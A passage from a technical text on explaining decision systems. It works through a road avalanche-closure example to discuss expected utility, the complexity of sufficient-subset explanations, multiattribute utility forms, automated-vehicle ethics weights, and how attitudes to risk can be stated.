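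A large number of cases, however, is an obstacle only if the rule has no shorter description. "Close if at least ten of the twenty warning signs are present" is one sentence, and it settles all 1,048,576 cases. An arbitrary rule on twenty inputs would need a separate entry for each case, while a rule that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off needs only 21 numbers, the twenty weights and the cut-off. Expected utility often compresses behaviour in this way. A person who has the 21 numbers can calculate the decision in any case, but she may not be able to predict the decision for a particular morning without doing the addition.

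### Different reasons for the same behaviour

Even a complete record of what a system does may not be enough to determine why it does it. A second road system could double every avalanche probability and halve the loss when an avalanche hits the open road, from $5n$ to $2.5n$. Its expected loss from leaving the road open would still be $2p\times 2.5n=5np$, and the loss from closing would still be $10+0.1n$, because that doesn't depend on whether there is an avalanche. As long as $p$ is at most 0.5, so that the doubled figure is still a probability, the two systems would make the same decision on every possible day, and no log of closures could be used to distinguish them.

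The difference can still matter. Suppose a new forecaster corrects the doubled probabilities but the losses stay unchanged. The second system now closes the road only when $2.5np$ exceeds $10+0.1n$, so with 100 vehicles its threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.08. The road becomes more dangerous because the doubled probabilities had been cancelling the error in the losses.

The ambiguity arises because only products of probability and utility enter the sum. Decision theorists discuss it as a problem of state-dependent utility. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, such as an avalanche or a quiet slope. Utility is state-dependent when the same result is worth different amounts in different states. Savage's 1954 theorem excludes state-dependent utility by assumption. One of its conditions, State Neutrality, requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state.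 Under all of the theorem's conditions, the preferences fit exactly one probability function, and the utilities are unique except for their unit and zero.

Savage's method needs more choices than decisions about a road provide. On a day when $p$ is 0.06, an auditor might offer each system two bonuses of equal size, one that pays if there is an avalanche and one that pays if a wheel with a 9 per cent chance comes up. The original system chooses the wheel bonus because 0.09 is more than 0.06. The doubled system estimates the chance of an avalanche at 0.12, so it chooses the avalanche bonus. This test distinguishes the systems only if the bonus is worth the same whether or not there is an avalanche. If the doubled system values it at 0.5 on avalanche days and about 1.07 on other days, the expected values of the two bonuses are again 0.06 and 0.09, and it also chooses the wheel bonus.

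The usual repair is to describe outcomes more fully. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a glass of lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. In the road example, the system would need a preference about an option that buries ten vehicles in an avalanche on a day when there is no avalanche. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such acts, but it allows the same preferences to fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce does not regard this as a defect. He would add conditions on the agent's judgements about which events are more likely than others, so that only one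 function fits. An auditor can get those judgements from a machine whose forecast can be opened and read, but not from one known only by its choices.

The theorems show only that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, so they don't determine which of several equally good sets of numbers a system contains.

Even when such numbers fit, they may not explain much. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, considers her own habit of drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the house. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting. A decision-theoretic model cannot just record a preference for coffee over tea, because her choices would then contradict each other. It has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, such as tea on the day of a meeting, when the tea is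 not horrible and this is not the last bag. Citing a preference for that whole bundle doesn't tell a listener which part of it mattered, or whether she chose the tea because of a given feature or in spite of it. Thoma compares this to a child who has swapped one picture card for another and, when asked why, answers that she preferred it. We are satisfied by a more general attitude, such as liking coffee, that recurs across many choices, and the analyst has to infer it from the pattern. Thoma concludes that the preferences in these models are best read as descriptions of choice behaviour, and she extends the argument to the utilities and probabilities.

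Her argument concerns people, and it has less force against the road system, whose engineers wrote down a charge of 5 per vehicle that applies every day. That charge plays the same role in an explanation as her liking for coffee. If the engineers had instead stored a separate utility for every fully described outcome, "This outcome scores 61.3" would be no better an explanation than the child's answer, even though the machine did contain that number.

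### What the explanation costs to compute

An explanation may exist but take too much computation to find. Complexity theory measures how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and researchers have applied it to models that include a simple kind of expected-utility rule. If the difference in expected utility between two options is a weighted sum of yes/no inputs, the rule is a linear classifier, or perceptron. It adds the weights of the inputs that are present and picks one option when the total passes a cut-off.

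Let the road carry 100 vehicles, so that it closes when $p$ is above 0.04, and let the forecast be

$$p=0.005+0.04\,x_1+0.02\,x_2+0.02\,x_3+0.01\,x_4$$

where each $x_i$ is 1 if a warning sign is present and 0 if not. The signs are heavy snowfall ($x_1$), strong wind ($x_2$), a sudden thaw ($x_3$) and skiers on the slope ($x_4$).

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* measures explanations by sufficient subsets. A set $S$ of inputs is locally sufficient for a case $x$ if fixing those inputs at their present values settles the decision, whatever the rest do:

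$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z$$

Here $f$ is the decision and $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ takes the inputs in $S$ from $x$ and the others from $z$. The set is globally sufficient if this also holds for every $x$. On a morning with all four signs, snowfall alone is locally sufficient because it brings $p$ to 0.045. Wind and thaw together are also sufficient. The smallest globally sufficient subset is snowfall, wind and thaw. It excludes skiers, despite their positive weight, because no combination of the other signs leaves $p$ close enough below 0.04 for an extra 0.01 to change the decision.

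The results use five complexity classes. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. $\Sigma_2^P$ is defined like NP, except that the checker can also get instant answers to coNP questions. #P contains the problems of counting the proofs of a "yes" answer to an NP problem. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class, and most computer scientists believe that no complete problem for any of the last four classes has an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time.

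| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient subset, one case | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Smallest sufficient subset, all cases | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Check a proposed subset, one case | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Check a proposed subset, all cases | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Count the situations that keep the decision, one case or all | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

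The smallest subset for a linear classifier is easier to find for one case than for all cases, the reverse of trees and neural networks. In a single case, each input makes a known contribution, so an algorithm can take the largest contributions first and stop when the rest could not reverse the decision. No such ranking holds across all cases. To confirm that skiers never matter, someone has to rule out every combination of the other signs that would land just under the cut-off. With twenty inputs, there are 524,288 combinations of the other nineteen. The problem is in coNP because a single counterexample, which is quick to check, would refute the claim.

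For trees, the global task has an advantage because there is exactly one minimal globally sufficient subset of inputs. An algorithm can discard inputs one at a time, in any order, and still reach that subset. There can be exponentially many minimal locally sufficient subsets. For example, under the rule that closes the road when at least ten of twenty warning signs are present, any ten signs are sufficient on a day with all twenty, so that single decision has 184,756 equally small explanations.

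The same rule shows that this measure tracks understanding only loosely. Its only globally sufficient subset contains all twenty inputs, because any sign can be the tenth. That is the worst possible result on this measure, yet a child could apply the rule. The coNP result for linear classifiers is also less forbidding than it sounds. Its proof relies on subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, which is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If all the probabilities are whole thousandths, $p$ can take only 1,001 values. A program can then go through the inputs one by one, record which totals are reachable, and answer the question of the skiers quickly even with hundreds of signs.

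Another theorem in the paper links this to the problem of combining local explanations. A contrastive subset is a set of inputs whose change could reverse a particular decision, and every globally sufficient subset must share at least one input with every contrastive subset of every case. So if an operator learns that changing wind alone would have reversed one morning's decision, wind belongs on the global list. Three well-chosen mornings are enough to put snowfall, wind and thaw on it. This is a sounder way to combine local explanations than averaging their scores, but proving that an input never matters would take a complete set of local explanations.

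The advantage of global explanation for trees depends on how a global explanation is defined. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, a partial list of input *values* that guarantees a decision, such as "if there is heavy snowfall, the road closes" or "if there is no snowfall and no wind, it stays open". This is far more useful than a list of the inputs the system consults to someone who wants to predict its decisions. For a single decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a rule of this kind with no superfluous conditions, but finding the shortest such rule is harder.

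Their analysis is parameterized, meaning that it measures running time against both the problem size $n$ and the length $k$ of the explanation. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time is some function of $k$ multiplied by a fixed power of $n$. In the larger class XP, $k$ may appear in the exponent of $n$. With $n=100$ and $k=5$, a time of $2^k n$ is 3,200 steps, and a time of $n^k$ is ten billion. Finding the shortest rule for a tree is in XP but W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. This holds for both the local and global versions, so the tree loses its global advantage when the explanation has to include values.

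Lists of if-then rules are harder to explain, even though they look like the most readable models. Even finding a guarantee with no superfluous conditions is coNP-hard (at least as hard as anything in coNP), both locally and globally, and it remains so when every rule in the list is short. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the number of rules is the parameter, so an engineer who rewrites an expected-utility system as a rule list has reason to limit the number of rules.

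Strict guarantees are also demanding in themselves. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, observe that a globally sufficient subset often includes nearly every input, and they relax the condition to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\Pr_{z}\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr)\bigr]\ge\delta$$

The system must make the same decision, with probability at least $\delta$, on two randomly drawn mornings that agree on the inputs in $S$. If the four warning signs are independent and each is present half the time, this probability is 0.81 for snowfall alone and 0.875 for snowfall with wind. An operator who accepts $\delta = 0.8$ can therefore watch only snowfall instead of three signs.

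Averaging also makes the computation easier. Adding an input to $S$ never lowers the average score, so an algorithm can start with every input and discard them one at a time while the score stays above $\delta$. When it stops, no more inputs can be discarded. The score for a single morning, however, can fall when $S$ gains an input. Suppose the road stays open on a morning with strong wind and no other sign. If $S$ is empty, a random morning has the same decision with probability 0.375. If $S$ contains the wind, the probability falls to 0.25, because windy mornings usually lead to closure. An algorithm that discards one input at a time can therefore stop too early, when a smaller set would still work.

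Bassan and his co-authors prove that this difference is general. When the averages are taken over a fixed set of recorded cases, finding an irreducible global subset is in P for any model that is quick to run. Finding a local one is NP-hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles (many decision trees whose outputs are combined). If the inputs are independent, a greedy algorithm that adds the most useful input at each step finds a global subset whose size is within a constant factor of the *smallest* one for a given set of records. For a single decision, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even when the records contain only one case.

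For global contrastive subsets, the "constant" factor grows with the logarithm of the number of records. Ten years of mornings give about 3,650 records, and the natural logarithm of 3,650 is 8.2. A guarantee that the list is at most about eight times as long as necessary is of little use with twenty inputs. For sufficient subsets, the bound has an additional term.

Koriche and Bounia object instead that recorded cases cover a negligible part of a large input space. Ten years of mornings are at most 0.35 per cent of the 1,048,576 situations, and an explanation fitted to them may miss combinations that have not yet occurred. They therefore assume that inputs are independent and that every combination has some chance of occurring, and look for the best explanation with at most $k$ inputs. Their algorithm queries the system on input combinations it selects and estimates how strongly different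 groups of inputs act together. It discards the weak groups, then picks the inputs that account for most of the remaining effect. With high probability, the resulting explanation's score is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score.

In the same setting, the local problem is hard to approximate even within a factor close to the total number of inputs, for both neural networks and decision trees. The global algorithm can also be slow, because its running time includes the factor $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$. For yes/no inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, this factor is 216,000 when $k$ is 3 and ten billion when $k$ is 5. In experiments on neural networks, the algorithm found the best subset more often than a greedy method did, especially as $k$ grew.

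Independence is a strong assumption for weather, since snow and wind tend to occur together. The relaxed explanations, like the strict subsets, are also just lists of inputs. The operator can see from snowfall's score of 0.81 that she should check it in the morning, but she still has to learn separately that snow means closure. That is easy in this example but would not be with five interacting inputs.

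### What explicit numbers are good for

The main advantage of a system that states its probabilities and utilities is still that people can inspect them and argue about them. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, warns that many machine-learning models rely on correlations among so many variables that people cannot follow them. A villager would find nothing to object to in a neural network's weights, but she can read the road's loss table, say that 5 per vehicle is too low a charge for an avalanche, and work out how a higher figure would change the threshold.

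An auditor can also test a stated probability without access to the forecasting model that produced it. Over 500 mornings with a true avalanche probability of 0.06, about 30 avalanches should reach the road. The original system's forecasts imply 30, and the doubled system's imply 60. No log of closures could distinguish the two systems, but the auditor can do so by comparing their forecasts with what happens on the slope. If the forecast comes from a neural network, she may still not be able to find out why it is wrong.

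Products of inputs, rival options, the number of situations and computational difficulty therefore restrict only behaviour-level explanation. The road's loss table stays just as short and readable when traffic varies or when nobody can find the shortest rule that predicts the barrier. These factors do not always prevent prediction, as the recipe for $n(p-0.02)$ and the rule of ten signs show, so an analyst has to test each system for a short description instead of assuming that it has none. The non-uniqueness of probabilities and utilities does not affect predictions, but it blocks objective-level explanation for an outsider, though only one who can see nothing but the choices.

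Even an auditor with full access needs the objective to be short enough to read. The road's loss table contains three numbers, but the table for a system that values outcomes on many attributes may contain thousands.

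## Choosing a utility function that can be read as a whole

Suppose the road authority now values outcomes on ten attributes, such as injuries, delay, repair costs and the villages' access to a hospital, and grades each on four levels. That makes $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible outcomes, too many for anyone to assign a utility to each one. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) point out in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* that a buyer can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but has trouble when the processor, disk, screen, memory and price all differ at once. Analysts therefore build the large utility function from ten small ones. Each small function $u_i$ covers one attribute and runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The number of additional values needed to combine them depends on the preferences the system is supposed to follow.

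### Three conditions on preferences

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the standard textbook on the conditions that matter here. All of them concern choices between lotteries.

An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between lotteries on that attribute alone stay the same at any fixed level of the others. To test this for delay, an analyst might offer a road official an even chance of no delay or four hours' delay, and ask what certain delay would be just as bad. If the official says two and a half hours when repair costs are low, and gives the same answer when they are middling and when they are high, delay is utility independent of repair costs. When each attribute is utility independent of all the rest, the utility function has the multilinear form

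$$u(x)=\sum_{S}k_S\prod_{i\in S}u_i(x_i)$$

where $S$ runs over every non-empty set of attributes and each set has its own scaling constant $k_S$. Three attributes need seven constants: three for single attributes, three for pairs and one for all three together. Ten attributes need $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$, of which 45 belong to pairs and 120 to triples.

Mutual utility independence extends the condition from single attributes to groups. Preferences between lotteries on any group of attributes must stay the same at any fixed level of the rest. The utility function then satisfies

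$$1+k\,u(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1+k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr]$$

which is the multiplicative form. It has one weight $k_i$ per attribute and a single interaction constant $k$, which follows from the weights because the best outcome must have utility 1. Ten attributes form 1,022 groups smaller than the whole set, but an analyst need not check them all. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives sufficient conditions with only as many assumptions as there are attributes, each about trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one. The paper sketches an application with six attributes, concerning the development of Mexico City's airport.

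Additive independence is stricter still. It requires that only the probabilities for each attribute taken separately should matter, and not which results occur together. In that case $k=0$ and

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,u_i(x_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i=1$$

so ten attributes need ten weights. Keeney and Raiffa advise analysts with four or more attributes to use only the additive and multiplicative forms. Abdellaoui and Gonzales trace the advice to the complexity of the multilinear form, which already has 15 constants at four attributes.

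### Testing the additive form with two lotteries

Patients from the villages reach the hospital by road or by helicopter. An analyst offers the official two lotteries, each settled by a fair coin. In the all-or-nothing lottery, both routes are available on heads and neither is on tails. In the one-route lottery, only the road is available on heads and only the helicopter on tails. Each route has an even chance of being available in both lotteries, so an additive utility function must rate the lotteries equally. An official who wants patients always to have some way out will prefer the one-route lottery, and that preference rules out the additive form.

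Suppose her utilities are 0 for neither route, 0.6 for the helicopter alone, 0.8 for the road alone and 1 for both. The all-or-nothing lottery averages 0.5 and the one-route lottery 0.7. With two attributes, the multiplicative form is

$$u=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+k\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2$$

and these utilities give $k_1=0.8$, $k_2=0.6$ and $k=(1-1.4)/0.48\approx-0.83$. A negative $k$ means that the attributes are substitutes, so having one makes the other less valuable. A positive $k$ means that they are complements, as a siren and a shelter might be if neither were much use without the other.

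If the analyst already knows that mutual utility independence holds, the official's indifference between the lotteries would be enough to show that the whole function is additive, however many attributes there are, because they all share the same $k$. The levels compared must differ in value, or the test shows nothing. Without mutual utility independence, indifference between one pair of lotteries proves little. For two attributes, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest repeating the test with three or four evenly spaced levels of each.

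Besides having a short list of weights, the additive form lets a reader consider each attribute separately, because the expected utility of an option is the weighted sum of the expected values of the $u_i$. The earlier table that split the convoy's loss into disruption and avalanche loss relied on this, as did the price list that Sukkerd and colleagues gave their participants. When attributes interact, the reader also needs to know which results tend to occur together. Suppose the road and the helicopter are each available on half of all days. Access to the hospital is worth 0.5 on average if the same storms stop both, but 0.7 if exactly one is available each day.

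### Between ten numbers and a thousand

The multiplicative form is nearly as short as the additive one, but its single $k$ makes every pair of attributes interact in the same direction, so it cannot treat the road and the helicopter as substitutes while treating the siren and the shelter as complements. It also sets the strength of each interaction at $k\,k_ik_j$, so two heavily weighted attributes must interact strongly even if the official thinks they are unrelated.

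Generalised additive utility allows interactions only where the analyst has found them. The function is a sum of smaller functions, each of which covers a group of attributes:

$$u(x)=\sum_{g}f_g(x_g)$$

Here $x_g$ stands for the levels of the attributes in group $g$. For the road authority, one group might be the road and the helicopter and another the siren and the shelter, with the other six attributes on their own. If all ten attributes are yes/no and the worst level of each group counts as 0, each pair needs three numbers and each single attribute one, 12 in all. A reader can see exactly which attributes interact and how, but this becomes harder when groups overlap. If the road also belongs to a group with the school bus, an analyst can add 0.1 to every open-road entry in the hospital table and subtract 0.1 from every open-road entry in the school table without changing any decision,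 so the tables don't determine how much of the road's value comes from the hospital.

A third approach, the Choquet integral, starts from a capacity, which gives a weight to every set of attributes instead of only to single ones. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) calls the full version hardly feasible, because someone would have to supply $2^n-2$ numbers, or 1,022 for ten attributes. The 2-additive version keeps only the terms for single attributes and pairs, and the same paper judges this sufficient for most applications. It can be written as

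$$C(x)=\sum_i\phi_i\,u_i-\tfrac12\sum_{i<j}I_{ij}\,|u_i-u_j|$$

where $u_i$ is short for $u_i(x_i)$. Ten attributes need ten values of $\phi_i$ and 45 of $I_{ij}$. According to *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (2019), $\phi_i$ is the average importance of an attribute, and the ten averages sum to 1. It is the Shapley formula again, applied this time to the capacity instead of to the output in one case. The interaction index $I_{ij}$ is positive for complements, so that an uneven result on the pair lowers the total, and negative for substitutes, so that a good value on one makes up for a bad value on the other.

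For the hospital, $\phi$ is 0.6 for the road and 0.4 for the helicopter, and $I$ is −0.4. An open road with a grounded helicopter scores $0.6+0.2=0.8$, as it should. But the 0.6 can mislead, because it is only the average of the road's two possible weights. The formula reduces to $0.8u_1+0.2u_2$ whenever the road's value is higher than the helicopter's, and to $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$ whenever it is lower. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) notes more generally that a criterion's importance in this model depends on what it contributes to every possible coalition of criteria. Ten attributes can be ranked from best to worst in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order can have its own set of weights, all generated by the same 55 numbers.

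The formula also subtracts one attribute's value from another's, so 0.6 on delay must be as good as 0.6 on repair costs. The multilinear form makes no such comparison. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) treats both as ways to extend a function of yes/no attributes to the values in between. The two extensions agree on the four extreme cases of the hospital example but not elsewhere. If both routes are at 0.5, the multilinear form gives 0.6 and the Choquet integral gives 0.5. An analyst therefore can't use the official's answers about extreme cases to choose between the two forms. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (Labreuche, 2008) derives the Choquet integral as the only formula that fits certain information about a person's preferences and meets some intuitive conditions.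 That is a reason to choose the model, but a model with 55 numbers is still just as hard to follow.

| Form | Constants for ten attributes | What a reader can state | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | How much of one attribute makes up for another, whatever else happens | Any interaction |
| Multiplicative | 10, which also fix $k$ | Whether the attributes are substitutes or complements in general | Pairs that differ from the general pattern |
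| Generalised additive, two pairs | 12 if all are yes/no | Which attributes interact, and how | An attribute's separate value where groups overlap |
| 2-additive Choquet | 55 | Each attribute's average importance and each pair's interaction | The weights that apply to a particular outcome |
| Multilinear | 1,023 | The effect of any combination, once someone looks it up | The overall pattern |

### Weights for automated vehicles

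Additive weights can also come from real people instead of an invented official. In the 2021 paper *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, List and colleagues asked 19 experts to weigh 13 harms and eight benefits of four policies for introducing automated vehicles. They combined the answers in a weighted sum, which favoured regulated private or fleet ownership over both the status quo and unregulated introduction. Anyone can read and dispute the 21 weights. But the list includes injury to others among the harms and a decrease in pedestrian injury and death among the benefits, so the sum can count the protection of pedestrians twice, and neither weight alone shows how much their safety affects the result.

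In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) estimated weights for the vehicle's own decisions. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78 per cent of them students, and excluded two after attention checks. Each participant saw 24 of 30 scenarios and chose one of two actions by the car, or neither. The scenarios described each action's outcome on six attributes with four levels each, which allows 4,096 combinations. Both actions led to severe injury or death in critical scenarios, and to minor injury or no harm in non-critical ones.

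The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, in which every option has a score $V$ and people choose option $A$ with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{V_A}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Each action's score is the sum of the weights for its attribute levels, plus a constant. Raising one action's score by 1 multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 2.7. Each gap below is the difference between the published weights for the two levels named.

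| Levels compared | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: death against severe injury, or minor injury against none | −1.15 | −1.12 |
| Psychological harm: severe trauma against moderate distress, or against none | −0.55 | −2.01 |
| Responsibility: victim not responsible against fully responsible | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Age: child against person over 80 | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legality of the car's action: severe violation against fully legal | −1.87 | −1.01 |
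| Environmental harm: high against minimal | −0.60 | −0.66 |

Even a short list of weights can be misread. The published weight for severe injury in critical scenarios is +0.45. Every action in those scenarios led to severe injury or death, so this weight affects the choice between two actions only through its difference from the −0.70 for death. It does not show that participants wanted people to be severely injured. Comparing individual weights between critical and non-critical scenarios is also risky, because logit weights are smaller when people choose less consistently. Ratios of weights within the same type of scenario avoid this problem. The victim's age counts about twice as much as environmental harm in critical scenarios, and about half as much in non-critical ones.

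The estimates are rough. The standard error of the critical weight for a child is 0.66, half the size of the weight. Many estimates were also too strongly correlated for the data to separate them well. Correlations exceeded 0.8 in absolute value for 13 pairs in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one. Gros and colleagues cut the models from 23 and 25 parameters to about 14 each before testing the predictions. The reduced models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants also disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A single list of weights may therefore describe an average that few participants would accept as their own.

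The researchers did not analyse interactions between attributes, but some participants described them. Several said that a victim's responsibility mattered less if the victim was a child. An additive function cannot express this, because it makes the difference in utility between a responsible and a blameless victim the same at every age. Gros and colleagues note that including interactions might improve the predictions.

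Another problem is that participants compared outcomes that were certain. In the hospital example, an analyst could assign a utility of 0 to having neither route, 0.69 to the helicopter alone, 1.10 to the road alone and 1.79 to both. These utilities are additive and rank the four outcomes exactly as the official does. However, they give her two lotteries the same expected utility, and she does not consider the lotteries equally good. An additive function that matches every ranking of outcomes that are certain can therefore still be wrong about risks, and a car in traffic has to choose between risks.

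### One list of weights, or several

*A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, an earlier study by Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), provides typical evidence against using a single list of weights. One hundred participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5 in pairs of critical and non-critical scenarios. The ratings of four attributes differed clearly between the two. Physical harm averaged 4.61 in critical scenarios and 3.91 in non-critical ones, and psychological harm averaged 3.69 and 2.81. The other two were rated more relevant in non-critical scenarios: the legality of the car's action rose from 2.42 to 3.07, and damage to the car from 2.01 to 3.80. The researchers conclude that the weights may have to change with the situation.

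However, ratings of relevance are weak evidence for that, because an attribute's relevance depends on both its weight and how much is at stake. A person who always valued a life at ten thousand times a dented bumper would still rate the bumper as relevant in a car park, where nobody is likely to die, and as irrelevant when a pedestrian is in danger, so fixed weights could produce the whole pattern. The choice experiment is better evidence because the balance between age and environmental harm changed when participants had to trade one against the other, although the large standard errors leave room for doubt.

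If the weights do change with the situation, two short lists of them are still easy to read. At the hospital, the road counts for 0.4 when the helicopter is flying and 0.8 when it is grounded, and a duty officer who knows both numbers still knows exactly how much the road counts. The lists become harder to read as the number of situations grows, since each additional yes/no feature that affects the weights can double the number of lists.

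The lists also need a rule for which one applies. For the road, the weather determines this before the system evaluates its options. In the vehicle study, the type of situation depends on how much harm each action would do, so two actions can belong to different types, and the two lists have no common scale for comparing the actions. Gros, Kester and colleagues handle this with a priority rule. If one action leads to severe injury or death and the other does not, the car takes the less harmful one, regardless of the other attributes.

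This is easy to state when outcomes are certain. When they are only probable, it is unclear whether an action with a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury counts as critical. If it does, the car must accept any amount of minor injury, lawbreaking and environmental damage to avoid that chance. This preference violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so no expected-utility function can represent it. If the designer sets a minimum probability, a tiny change in the estimated probability can make the car switch from one list to the other. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that such a classification would have grey zones, and that braking could turn a critical situation into a non-critical one while the car is still deciding. A reader therefore needs the rule for choosing between the lists as well as the lists themselves, and in borderline cases that rule may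 matter more than any of the weights.

### When the readable form does not fit

Suppose the road authority adopts an additive function for access to the hospital anyway. If the four combinations of road and helicopter are equally common, the best-fitting weights are 0.6 for the road and 0.4 for the helicopter. The function then subtracts 0.6 for closing the road, whether or not the helicopter is flying. By the official's own preferences, closing the road lowers utility by 0.4 when the helicopter is flying and by 0.8 when it is grounded.

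Whether this changes a decision depends on the expected avalanche harm from leaving the road open. If that harm is measured on the same scale and adds to the loss of access, the road stays open under both functions when the harm is below 0.4 and closes under both when it is above 0.8. At 0.7, the road always closes under the additive function. The official would have kept it open on a day when the helicopter was grounded, so closing it then lowers expected utility by 0.1. At 0.5, the road stays open under the additive function even when the helicopter is flying, although she would have closed it.

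If the helicopter flies on half of all days, the additive function's errors cancel on average. But storms that load the slope with snow also ground helicopters, so on most days when closing the road is a serious option, the function underestimates the harm of closing it. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* discusses using a simple form as an approximation when the assumptions fail. An analyst who does this should therefore check the approximation on days when the decision is close.

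If the system itself runs on the additive weights 0.6 and 0.4, they explain its decisions exactly, and the fault is in the values it was given. A villager who reads that closing the road always lowers utility by 0.6 can object that this is too low when the helicopter can't fly. If the system runs on the official's full preferences and only the published explanation is additive, the explanation is false, and a villager who relies on it will expect closures that don't happen. In either case, the authority doesn't need all 1,023 numbers to fix the problem. If the road and the helicopter are the only pair that fails the lottery test, adding one constant for that pair to the original ten corrects the function, and the reader has 11 numbers to learn.

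## Stating risk limits and attitudes to risk as a policy

The weights in a utility function show how bad each outcome is. Two authorities that agree on every weight may still disagree about how to treat a small chance of disaster. A designer can build an attitude to risk into the utility numbers, where it is hard to see, or state it as a separate rule that people can read and dispute.

### An attitude hidden in a curve

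A person is risk averse if she accepts a lower average result in return for results that are less spread out. In the talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma gives the example of someone who takes a certain £100 over an even chance of £300 or nothing, although the gamble averages £150. Maximising expected utility can lead to this choice if utility rises more slowly than money. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 8.66.

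An engineer can make a similar change to the two-option road system by replacing every loss $L$ with $e^{L/250}-1$, which gives large losses more weight relative to small ones. With 100 vehicles, the loss from an avalanche on the open road changes from 500 to 6.389, and the loss from closing changes from 20 to 0.0833. The closing threshold falls from 0.04 to $0.0833/6.389$, or about 0.013.

Suppose the avalanche probability is 0.02 this morning. The original system leaves the road open, because it compares an expected loss of 10 with 20 for closing. The altered system closes the road, because it compares 0.128 with 0.083. Those two numbers fully explain the decision, and a driver can check the arithmetic, but she can't tell from them that the system is risk averse. The original losses made an avalanche 25 times as bad as a closure, and the altered ones make it 77 times as bad. She might reasonably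 conclude that the authority puts a higher value on the vehicles. A risk-neutral system that assigned a loss of 15.3 per vehicle instead of 5 would have the same threshold on days with 100 vehicles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the ambiguity with two coffee drinkers who each prefer one cup to a coin-flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not want to risk having none. Under expected utility theory, both must have the same kind of utility curve, although their reasons differ.

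A curve that looks mild at low stakes can also become extreme at high ones. The encyclopedia cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. The road has a similar problem. With 20 vehicles, the altered losses lower the closing threshold only from 0.12 to 0.10. With 500, they lower it from 0.024 to 0.000012, or about 1 in 81,000. An engineer who tried out the curve on quiet days would not expect the system to close the road for such a small chance of an avalanche.

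One remedy is to translate the result back into ordinary losses. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain result that would be just as good or bad. *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis* (Danielson, 2023) defines the risk premium as the gap between the gamble's average and its certainty equivalent. At a probability of 0.02, the altered system treats the open road as equivalent to a certain loss of 30, although the average loss is only 10, so the premium is 20. The authority can then give drivers an explanation they can dispute: "Staying open loses 10 on average, but we count the risk as a certain loss of 30, and closing loses 20." It can do this only if it has kept the original losses as well as the altered ones.

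### Stating the attitude separately

Some theories change the weight of each outcome instead of its loss. In the rank-dependent theories that the encyclopedia surveys, this weight depends on the outcome's probability and on its rank from worst to best. For example, the road system could raise the avalanche probability to the power of three-quarters before multiplying by the loss, which makes a 2 per cent chance count as 5.3 per cent. The loss table stays readable, and one extra line describes the attitude to risk. But someone who saw only the system's decisions could mistake the extra weight for a forecast that was too high.

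A limit is easier to state. The system rejects any option whose chance of a loss above a stated size exceeds a stated level, then picks the option with the lowest expected loss from the rest. In symbols, option $i$ passes if

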